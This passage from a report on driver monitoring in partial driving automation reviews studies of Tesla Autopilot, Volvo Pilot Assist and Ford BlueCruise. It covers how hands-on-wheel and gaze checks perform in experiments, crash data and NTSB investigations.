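| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Reagan and colleagues compared the conditions with odds ratios, which divide the odds of a behaviour in one condition by its odds in another. The odds are the share of time with the behaviour divided by the share without it. In weeks 3 and 4, group A's odds of having both hands off were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Group C's odds were 11.3 times those of manual driving in the first half and 8.4 times in the second.

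In the second half, group B's odds of distraction were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it. The odds for groups A and C were 1.2 and 1.3 times as high, differences small enough to be due to chance. In the first half, group C's odds were 2.3 times as high with Pilot Assist.

A hands-on check can miss drivers who are doing other things. Group B's drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel practically all the time with Pilot Assist, so even a perfect detector would not have warned them. Yet in the second half they spent a quarter of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like.

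Group C had the most insistent warnings and also the most distraction. This doesn't mean the new warnings failed, because the researchers also recruited group C for frequent motorway driving, and its training stressed the system's benefits and included a demonstration by a researcher. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that heavy exposure to roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction.

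Group C's hands-off episodes averaged about four seconds in both halves, while group A's grew from 5.4 to 11.1 seconds. Volvo's representatives considered the shorter episodes consistent with the aim of the updates, which also let drivers steer more without switching lane centring off. Most of group C's episodes were probably too short for a warning to have ended them, although drivers who have experienced the warnings before may let go for less time.

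### Two ways to read the evidence

The main evidence that warnings work comes from the Autopilot study. Drivers stopped 98% of the alerts in the first phase, and escalations and lockouts became rarer. The driver with 12 lockouts also began to respond more quickly. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Mueller concluded that escalating reminders that engage several senses are very effective at changing behaviour.

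In the same article, Harkey made the opposing argument that drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. The rise in first-phase alerts, the extra hands-off time and the quicker release of the wheel afterwards all fit his description.

The two accounts are compatible, because the warnings did change the behaviour that the car measured. It is harder to tell whether drivers ended up safer. Multiplying the alert rates by their average lengths gives about 16 minutes of active alerts per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 minutes in week 4. The total hardly changed, but more of it came from short alerts. Longer lapses are generally more dangerous, so this shift could reduce risk. However, more of the alerts in week 4 involved drivers whose hands were off the wheel, and IIHS points out that frequent short lapses can leave little useful attention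 in between.

The Autopilot study also lacks a comparison group that drove without warnings, so some of the change may reflect drivers getting used to the car, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. And because the video coding starts from the alerts, a driver who learned the timer and always nudged the wheel in time to prevent an alert would not appear in the data.

### What 14 or 29 drivers cannot show

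Four of the 14 Autopilot drivers experienced a lockout. The 95% confidence interval for the share among similar new users is 8% to 58%, but this assumes a random sample, and these drivers were volunteers and mostly men. Drivers received an average of 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few people supplied a large part of the data. Sunglasses, darkness and other problems left 11 of the 16 lockouts without usable data on where the driver was looking.

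The Volvo samples are smaller than the number of drivers suggests. The ten drivers in Group A used Pilot Assist for a total of only about an hour in the second half of the trial, so the 6.2% of that time they spent with their hands off the wheel was less than four minutes, in roughly 20 episodes. The group's odds ratio of 17.4 has a 95% interval of 3.4 to 88. Drivers probably let go of the wheel more with Pilot Assist, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

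Neither study is large enough to measure crashes, and a month is too short to show drivers' long-term habits. Mueller and colleagues expect their results to apply better to new owners than to experienced ones.

### IIHS's recommendations for the warnings

IIHS published design recommendations in 2020, before the Autopilot study. They set out five steps for a driver whose attention has wandered:

1. A brief visual reminder.
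2. A more urgent visual reminder, with a sound or a physical signal such as seat vibration.
3. Visual, audible and physical alerts together.
4. The same three alerts plus pulses of the brakes, while the car leaves a larger gap to the vehicle ahead.
5. Hazard lights and a gradual stop, ideally on the shoulder, followed by a lockout for the rest of the drive.

A driver who sets off too many reminders should also lose access, even without reaching the fifth step. That rule would apply to someone who answers every alert with a nudge and then lets go again. IIHS also wants cars to monitor drivers in several ways at once, including by how quickly they respond to reminders, and to let drivers share the steering with lane centring.

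IIHS (2024) later set time limits for the sequence, asking for two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, and a third kind or the start of a slowdown before 20 seconds. On the study's Model 3, the sequences that escalated were silent for an average of 13 seconds after the first alert, so they would have missed the 10-second limit. When IIHS tested production cars, one system began to slow the car after 16 seconds, while seven others did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

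Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021), in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, warn carmakers that adopting only some of their recommendations could make disengagement more dangerous. For example, the Autopilot results suggest that if a car escalates its warnings quickly but checks only torque, drivers have more reason to learn to nudge the wheel but no more reason to watch the road.

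After the Autopilot study, Mueller and colleagues suggested that the car could warn sooner or escalate faster for drivers who have recently set off many alerts, let alerts progress far before responding, or gone straight back to what they were doing. They call this idea speculative. They also expect that earlier alerts and faster escalation for all drivers would leave less time for distraction, but say this still needs testing.

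## Whether hands on the wheel mean a driver who can respond

Warnings can bring a driver's hands back to the wheel, but this prevents a crash only if the driver then notices the hazard and acts in time. Researchers test whether holding the wheel makes that more likely by staging an automation failure and comparing drivers who are holding the wheel with those who are not.

### What a hand on the wheel adds

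Holding the wheel saves a driver the time needed to reach for it, which is about 0.3 seconds according to the studies reviewed in *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a report the engineering company fka wrote for the German carmakers' association. A car at 120 km/h travels 10 metres in that time. The delay matters little if the driver has several seconds to respond, but it can matter a great deal when the car itself steers the wrong way.

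Suppose lane centring misreads a marking and the car starts to accelerate sideways at a = 0.8 m/s². If the driver starts to correct after t seconds and steers back equally hard, the total sideways drift is

drift = a × t²

Half of the sideways drift happens before the driver corrects the steering, and half while the car loses its sideways speed. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If the driver reacts after 1 second, the car drifts 0.8 metres and stays in the lane. If the driver needs another 0.3 seconds to reach the wheel, the car drifts 1.35 metres and crosses the line.

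A driver holding the wheel can also feel lane centring turn it, and so may notice a steering error before seeing its effect. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a driver holding the wheel may counter an abrupt steering error by reflex.

Neither advantage helps much if the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle. The wheel stays still, so the driver feels no warning and has to see the danger and decide to act. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver will do so, because some drivers using Pilot Assist kept a hand there while distracted.

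### The Volvo test-track experiments

The best-known test of hands on the wheel is reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). The participants were 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden, following a car steered by a robot. For half an hour, at up to 70 km/h, the XC90 steered itself and kept its distance almost perfectly.

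Then the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable copy of a stationary car. The driver had about three seconds, or 60 metres, to avoid it. The object had also been briefly visible several seconds earlier, when the road went over a crest, before the lead car hid it again.

In the first experiment, which served as a baseline, thirty drivers were told that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it, with their hands off the wheel. They got no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one driver steered before it did.

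In the other two experiments the car did not brake, and the drivers knew more about its limits. Sixteen read a two-page manual, and 60 had half an hour of training that covered obstacles the car would not detect. All 76 got reminders if they looked away too much. Thirty of the 60 trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. An experimenter in the back seat watched each of these drivers on video and triggered a message after five seconds with hands off the wheel, then added a sound after ten. Using a human observer avoided the errors of torque and capacitive sensors.

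| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Gaze | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Gaze | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Gaze | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Gaze and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Gaze and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

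The experiment shows that drivers can hold the wheel, face the road and still crash. It provides less evidence on whether requiring hands on the wheel changes the risk. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval for the requirement's effect is wide, from a crash rate about 16 percentage points lower to one 29 points higher. Both groups also got gaze reminders, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding a hands check to a gaze check.

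### Waiting for the car to act

Pipkorn and colleagues used recordings of the 76 drives to time each driver's response. With or without the hands-on requirement, the median driver showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the median driver started to steer only 1.3 seconds before the object with the requirement and 1.6 seconds without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Part of the six-second delay between surprise and steering arose because the lead car hid the object again. Even so, drivers took much longer to decide than the 0.3 seconds they needed to reach the wheel.

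In the last two seconds, all but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and about half never started to steer.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. The car had driven without error for half an hour, slowing whenever the lead car did, and many drivers assumed it would also deal with the object. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8. Pipkorn and colleagues found that 21 of the 46 drivers with high trust crashed and none of the other 30 did. High-trust drivers also steered later, 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers.

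The explanation fits what drivers said in interviews. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have inferred from their own inaction that they trusted the car. Ordinary inattention may also have contributed. In the last five seconds, 38% of the trained drivers who crashed glanced away from the road, compared with 7% of those who did not crash.

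A recent failure did not reliably correct the drivers' expectations. Fifteen minutes before the garbage bag appeared, the system had failed for the 16 drivers who had read the manual, and the car had drifted into the next lane. Six did not steer back. Five of the 16 then hit the bag, about the same share as in the groups that had not experienced a drift. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers may have regained their trust within those 15 minutes.

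The 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a real road, because there was no other traffic, experimenters sat in the car, and the objects were soft. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had deliberately not intervened, and some drivers pointed out that a collision in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous.

### Experiments in which holding the wheel helped

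Other experiments found a large benefit from keeping hands on the wheel. In a conference paper, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) studied a silent failure, in which the automation stops working properly without warning the driver. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after an average of 3.7 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted across the lane boundary.

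The 4.8-second gap is 16 times the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach the wheel, so most of it must come from noticing the failure sooner or deciding sooner to act. A driver holding the wheel may feel the steering change, which would help in a lane drift but not with an undetected object. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an earlier lane-drift experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, in which drivers who had to put their hands back on the wheel after ignoring gaze reminders intervened more successfully.

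*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reports results that felt steering cannot explain. Students spent just under three minutes in a desktop driving simulator, with a number-memory task on a laptop beside them. The simulated car steered itself at 70 km/h but would drive straight into two obstacles, a fallen tree and later a stalled motorcycle. Thirteen students supervised with their hands off the wheel and 13 with a hand on it.

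Ten of the hands-off students did not respond to the tree, compared with two of the hand-on students. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tries. The tree probably made the students more alert, and only two in each group did not respond to the motorcycle. None of the 12 students who drove without automation hit either obstacle.

The supervising group with hands off the wheel looked away 76% of the time and the group with a hand on it looked away 74% of the time, so holding the wheel didn't make the students watch the road more. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel may prime people to think of themselves as the driver and to steer.

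The instructions and the scoring may also explain the result. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that students may have been unsure which responses were allowed, and being told to hold the wheel would suggest that steering was. The researchers also counted any change in the steering or brake signal between the tree's appearance and contact as a response, so a small movement of a resting hand might have counted as an attempt to avoid the tree.

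Simulators can bias this comparison in either direction. Cabrall's simulator had no realistic steering forces or motion, which removed much of what a hand could feel and may have hidden a benefit of holding the wheel. But two obstacles in under three minutes is far more than drivers meet on the road, and hitting a simulated one is harmless. A driver who has used a system for months without a failure may behave more like the trusting drivers on the Volvo track.

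### Hands-free driving with a gaze check

The experiments so far compare hand positions, but carmakers choose between complete systems. In a hands-free system, monitoring the driver's gaze may make up for the longer reach to the wheel. To test this, fka and its university partners ran four simulator studies and a field test around Munich, comparing hands-free systems that monitored gaze with hands-required systems that monitored the hands.

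fka found no systematic disadvantage for hands-free driving in how quickly or how well drivers intervened. Attention to the road was similar or better with the gaze check. With both kinds of system, some drivers failed to intervene or intervened badly, but fka could not clearly link any incident to the position of the driver's hands. In the earlier studies that fka reviewed, however, drivers looked away more with hands-free systems that had no gaze check than with hands-required systems, and responded slightly later and less well when asked to take over.

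The association that funded the work represents carmakers with an interest in selling hands-free systems. The studies always paired the gaze check with permission to let go, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Drivers in hands-required mode sometimes let go, and drivers in hands-free mode often kept hold, which reduced the difference between the two groups. The studies also did not test drivers holding an object, who would take longer to get their hands back to the wheel than drivers with empty hands in their lap.

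Another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that drivers took their first relevant action later, and closer to a collision, with hands-free automation than when driving manually. The two conditions differed in both automation and hand position, so either or both could have caused the delay.

Together, the experiments suggest that holding the wheel helps most when the steering fails and the driver has little time to respond. It helps less, and perhaps not at all, when the driver is already looking at the road but expects the car to brake. A gaze check can detect a driver who is not looking at the road, but neither it nor a hands-on-wheel check detects a driver who is wrong about what the car will do.

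### Cooperative steering

If drivers crash because they rely on the car to respond, one remedy is to keep them steering. Cooperative steering allows this by keeping lane centring active while the driver makes small corrections. In cars without it, a correction interrupts lane centring, and the driver may have to switch it back on.

This is a particular problem in cars that check for hands by torque. The driver must push the wheel hard enough for the car to register a hand, but not so hard that lane centring switches off. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a driver who finds it hard to show that their hands are on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Tesla's Autopilot. Such drivers learn that steering can switch the system off.

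*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. It examined whether drivers' intentions depend on how the system responds when they steer. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept steering along with the driver, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped steering when the driver steered. Each pair included one system with a hands-free mode and one that required hands on the wheel, so a difference between the pairs is unlikely to come only from whether drivers could let go.

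Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a car of their own brand. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. In a third, the truck and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed. The table gives the answers of owners whose cars had cooperative steering relative to the other owners.

| Scenario | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep hands off the wheel |
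|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Trailer on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These differences are relative. For example, if 20 in 100 of the other owners would keep their hands off the wheel beside the weaving trailer, about 10 in 100 owners with cooperative steering would.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, thinks drivers may be less willing to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time. Most owners believed their system allowed cooperative steering even when it did not, so any effect would have to come from habit and not from knowing how the system works. The result could also reflect differences between people who buy a Ford or a Nissan and people who buy a Tesla or a Cadillac. The survey measured only what owners said they would do while watching a video, with no risk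 and plenty of time to think. In the Volvo track experiments, drivers who had learned that the car would not detect obstacles still waited for it to avoid one.

There is little evidence on what drivers do with cooperative steering. Volvo's Pilot Assist updates allowed more cooperative steering, but the groups in those trials differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) observed 24 people in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h, and on each automated drive the car would have hit a motorcyclist unless they steered away. In one mode, called haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at once. In the other, any driver torque above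 0.2 N·m switched off the automation's steering until the torque had stayed below that level for a second. A resting hand can exceed 0.2 N·m; in the earlier worked example, it applied 0.57 N·m.

Drivers felt less understood by the car when its torque conflicted with theirs. They said they disliked resistance to their steering and liked gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go. Sharing the wheel can therefore feel worse than driving alone if the car pushes against the driver's steering. The controller that Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues propose also uses forces on the wheel so that the driver and the car can steer together.

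George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because they tested few drivers, all between 23 and 36 years old. They had also warned the drivers that the automation might cause a collision, which removed much of the false confidence that Victor and colleagues blame for the crashes on the Volvo track.

### Why crash rates do not settle the question

Real crashes would be better evidence than staged ones, but the available comparisons cover whole partial automation systems, not hands-on-wheel detection alone. IIHS (2024) compared crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found little evidence that it prevents crashes.

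Earlier HLDI analyses of insurance claims found that 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. In BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, adaptive cruise control was associated with a larger reduction in these claims, but lane centring brought no statistically significant further reduction.

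Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states, and at first the Nissan figures looked promising. Rogues with warning and emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead at a rate 49% lower than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. The rate was 54% lower for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with ProPILOT Assist. The last two figures imply about 17% fewer of these crashes with ProPILOT Assist than with adaptive cruise control alone.

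But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The benefit was also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. Cicchino concluded that other differences between the cars or their drivers probably explained the reduction. For the BMWs, she could compare only crashes in which the car left its lane, and she found no significant effect.

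These results cannot isolate the effect of hands-on detection, partly because the records do not show whether the automation was on. If drivers used the automation for a tenth of their mileage and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in those miles, total crashes would fall by only about 2%, assuming crash risk per mile was otherwise the same everywhere. An effect that small would be hard to separate from the effects of differences in headlights and drivers.

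Even a record of when the automation was on would not isolate the effect of the hands check. ProPILOT Assist in these Rogues always came with its hands-on requirement, so there was no group of the same cars with only the automation for comparison. If the automation raised the crash rate by 25% because drivers paid less attention, and the check then cut that higher rate by 20%, the crash rate would be the same as if neither had any effect (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

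Isolating the effect of the hands check would require cars with the same lane centring but different checks, driven on the same roads, with a log of which mode was active. Ford's BlueCruise comes close because the same car has both hands-on and hands-free modes. However, the hands-free mode is limited to fewer roads and lower speeds, so a raw comparison of crashes per mile would mix the effect of the hands check with the effects of road and speed.

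## What crash investigations found

Crash investigations involve real traffic and drivers who were not expecting a test. But investigators usually have only the data the car stored, while experimenters can choose what goes wrong and film how the driver responds. Six NTSB investigations directly concern driver monitoring. Four involved Teslas that checked steering torque, and two involved Fords in hands-free mode, which checked only gaze. The NTSB looks for causes and recommends changes, but only a regulator such as NHTSA can order them.

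### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The car went under the trailer, and the Tesla's driver died. According to NHTSA, the driver did not brake or steer, and the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not slow the car.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the NTSB found that it detected driver torque on the steering wheel for 25 seconds of that time, about 1%. A relaxed hand may not register as torque, so this record is not enough to support CleanTechnica's (2017) claim that the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. But the car warned him seven times on the display and six times with a sound, and each period of torque followed a warning, so he was probably touching the wheel mainly to end the warnings.

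In this crash, the sensor's reading was probably right most of the time, but the car let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods before warning them. Above 45 mph, it waited between one and five minutes before its first warning, and longer when following another vehicle, according to the NTSB. At 45 mph or less, it gave no hands-off warning except on some curves. At 74 mph, the speed the driver had set, a car travels about 10 kilometres in five minutes.

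A driver could also restart the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel, and changing the cruise speed reset the timer too. The Williston driver's last action recorded by the car was raising his cruise speed, just under two minutes before the crash.

The driver had time to avoid the lorry. NHTSA estimated that it should have been visible for at least seven seconds (Fortune, 2017), and in the NTSB's simulations he had at least 10.4 seconds.

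NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, but the NTSB recommended that six carmakers find a better way to sense whether a driver was engaged. It described torque on the steering wheel as an indirect measure of engagement and noted that the weight of the driver's hands was enough to register.

### Culver City and Mountain View, 2018

On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of a motorway in Culver City, California. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated from 21 mph towards its set speed of 80 mph. A fire engine was parked across the lane. Autopilot detected it 0.49 seconds before impact, according to Consumer Reports, and the car hit it at 30.9 mph. Nobody was hurt. The driver told the NTSB that he had not seen the fire engine until after the crash.

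According to a news account on techyes, *Tesla autopilot crash culver city 2018 ntsb report*, Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes and 4 seconds when a Tesla crashed in Culver City in 2018. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time, or about 4.5%. It had given several hands-off alerts in the last 13 minutes.

Tesla told Consumer Reports that it had since adjusted the intervals between hands-on warnings and the conditions that trigger them. It also said that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those without assistance. That comparison is hard to interpret, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

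The Mountain View crash, two months later, is more instructive because the driver's hands were on the wheel for much of the last minute before impact. A Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 in California, on the driver's usual route to work. Where an exit lane split off to the left, Autopilot steered the car into the paved triangle between the lanes. The car then accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph and hit a damaged crash barrier at 70.8 mph. The driver died.

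Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes when the Tesla crashed in Mountain View. The car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert to put hands on the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018). ISHN reported that the car detected the driver's hands three times in the last minute, for a total of 34 seconds. The driver was therefore fairly attentive by the standard of the hands check.

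The NTSB concluded that the driver was most likely distracted by a game on his phone. CollisionWeek (2020) reports that the car began to steer left 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet before the barrier, and detected no driver torque from then until impact. Even a 15-second timer would not have warned him, because he had been steering, or at least pushing on the wheel, a few seconds earlier.

The car steered wrongly, and experiments suggest that holding the wheel helps in this kind of failure. The hands check could not provide that benefit because it let the driver keep their hands off the wheel for far longer than the six seconds that mattered.

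### Delray Beach, and the case against torque alone

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the collision, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for slightly less than the last eight seconds. No hands-on warning in use at the time could have come soon enough.

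The NTSB found that torque monitoring had failed differently in three crashes. At Williston, the car detected the missing torque but reacted far too slowly. At Mountain View, the driver applied enough torque to satisfy the check while he was probably playing a game. At Delray Beach, the lapse in torque was shorter than the time the system allowed before a warning. A more sensitive wheel sensor would not have fixed any of these problems.

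In its Mountain View report, the NTSB called driver-applied torque "an ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement". It found that Tesla's alerts came too late to prompt a response that could have prevented the crash, and it listed ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor in its probable cause statement. It asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then asked NHTSA to make them compulsory.

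The NTSB also repeated its 2017 recommendation to the six carmakers, all of which relied on torque alone. By March 2026 it rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable, a rating Tesla had already received in the Mountain View report.

### The Autopilot recall of 2023

The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to examine whether Autopilot's limits and the likelihood of misuse made it unsafe. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autosteer's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turned Autosteer on away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise it.

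NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role, and it considered Tesla's checks on driver engagement too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Some cars had crashed after receiving the update, and NHTSA's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

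The recall mainly addressed the timing and force of the warnings, which was the weakness in the Williston crash. It did much less about the weakness in the Mountain View crash, where the driver passed the hands check without paying attention. Software can make a car warn earlier, but a torque sensor still can't detect whether the driver is paying attention.

### San Antonio, 2024

The two Ford crashes happened within nine days of each other, and both involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode. The first was at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane for reasons the NTSB could not determine. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. The Mach-E hit the CR-V at 74.7 mph without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

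The road was straight and lit, with little traffic. The Honda was in clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver ahead had seen it in time to change lanes. The Ford driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station, and told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

The gaze tracker gave him two audible warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The second came early enough for him to stop, because the Honda was still about 270 metres away and a driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard, at 0.8 g, would have needed about 140 metres. No stronger warning followed, so he presumably looked up before going back to the screen.

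For the last five seconds the car stored his gaze five times a second. The sequence was:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He looked at the road for 1 second out of 5. (One passage of the NTSB's report gives a total of 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances add up to 1.) Each glance at the road reset the five-second timer, and the last appeared in only one reading. None of his looks at the screen exceeded the two seconds that NHTSA's design guidelines allow for a single glance, so a check of individual glances would not have flagged any of them. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

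Drivers who glance only briefly at the road are especially likely to miss a hazard they don't expect. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, in which people watched short clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

The NTSB says the driver was not touching the wheel, based on a photograph the cabin camera took two seconds before impact. This is weak evidence because the photograph shows no hands but also leaves the wheel out of frame, so the driver could have been resting a hand on the rim.

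The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation. Ignorance of the system is an unlikely explanation, because the driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood that he had to supervise.

### Philadelphia, 2024

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra without braking or steering. The crash killed the Prius and Elantra drivers, who were outside their cars or getting out.

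The NTSB estimated that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, above the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found THC from cannabis. The curve and crest of the road limited her view to about 524 feet, which gave her five seconds to react at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight if she had been driving at the speed limit. A car ahead had also swerved around the stopped vehicles, which may have left her even less time.

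The car warned the driver once for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as continuously on the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

The photograph from two seconds before impact shows the driver upright with her eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the wheel. Her left hand held a dark object with a straight lower edge and rounded corners, with her thumb wrapped around it. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone, so they do not know whether she had an app open.

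A hands check would probably not have helped, because forearms on the rim can register as hands. If this driver's did, a car that required both wheel contact and a forward gaze would have detected both.

### The test with a phone on the steering wheel

On 21 November 2024, at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, NTSB investigators recreated the Philadelphia driver's position to test whether the gaze tracker could register a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. They sat a volunteer in a parked 2022 Mach-E and adjusted the steering column until the camera's live picture matched the one from the crash. The volunteer held a six-by-three-inch phone so that only its bottom edge was in the picture.

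He then looked in turn at the phone and at markers on and just below the windshield, confirming aloud where he was looking each time. Investigators noted how the system classified his gaze. They ran the test with the phone upright, with it sideways and with no phone.

| Where the volunteer looked | How the system classified it |
|---|---|
| Phone, held upright | Windshield |
| Phone, held sideways | Windshield |
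| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Markers on the windshield | Windshield |
| Markers just below the windshield | Instruments, but it alternated with windshield in one case |

The tracker was accurate about direction. It distinguished the windshield from the dashboard a few inches below, and its only mixed result came when the sideways phone forced the volunteer to move his head. It placed the phone in the windshield zone because the phone was between his eyes and the glass. The camera could not show the phone's position because its view did not include the space above the wheel.

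The test used one person in a stationary car, and he was three inches taller than the driver. It showed that looking at a phone in this position can count as looking at the road, but it did not show what the driver was looking at. The NTSB therefore says only that the limitation "would have permitted" her to use the phone without an alert.

### How torque and gaze checks missed inattention

The six cases differ in what the car measured and in where the check broke down.

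| Crash | What the car checked | What it recorded | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Torque | Torque for 25 seconds of 37 minutes | Late warnings that a touch could reset |
| Culver City, 2018 | Torque | Hands detected for 78 seconds of 29 minutes | Long periods without hands between warnings |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Torque | Hands detected for 34 of the last 60 seconds, none in the last 6 | Driver probably playing a phone game between touches |
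| Delray Beach, 2019 | Torque | No hands for almost 8 seconds | Lapse shorter than the timer |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Gaze | Road glances totalling 1 second of the last 5 | Each glance reset the timer |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Gaze | Eyes on the windshield for all of the last 5 seconds | Phone in the line of sight to the road |

Torque monitoring did not detect that these drivers were distracted because it did not measure where they were looking. The driver in the Mountain View crash could meet its requirements while playing a game on his phone. Gaze monitoring would have had a good chance of detecting this if he was holding the phone low.

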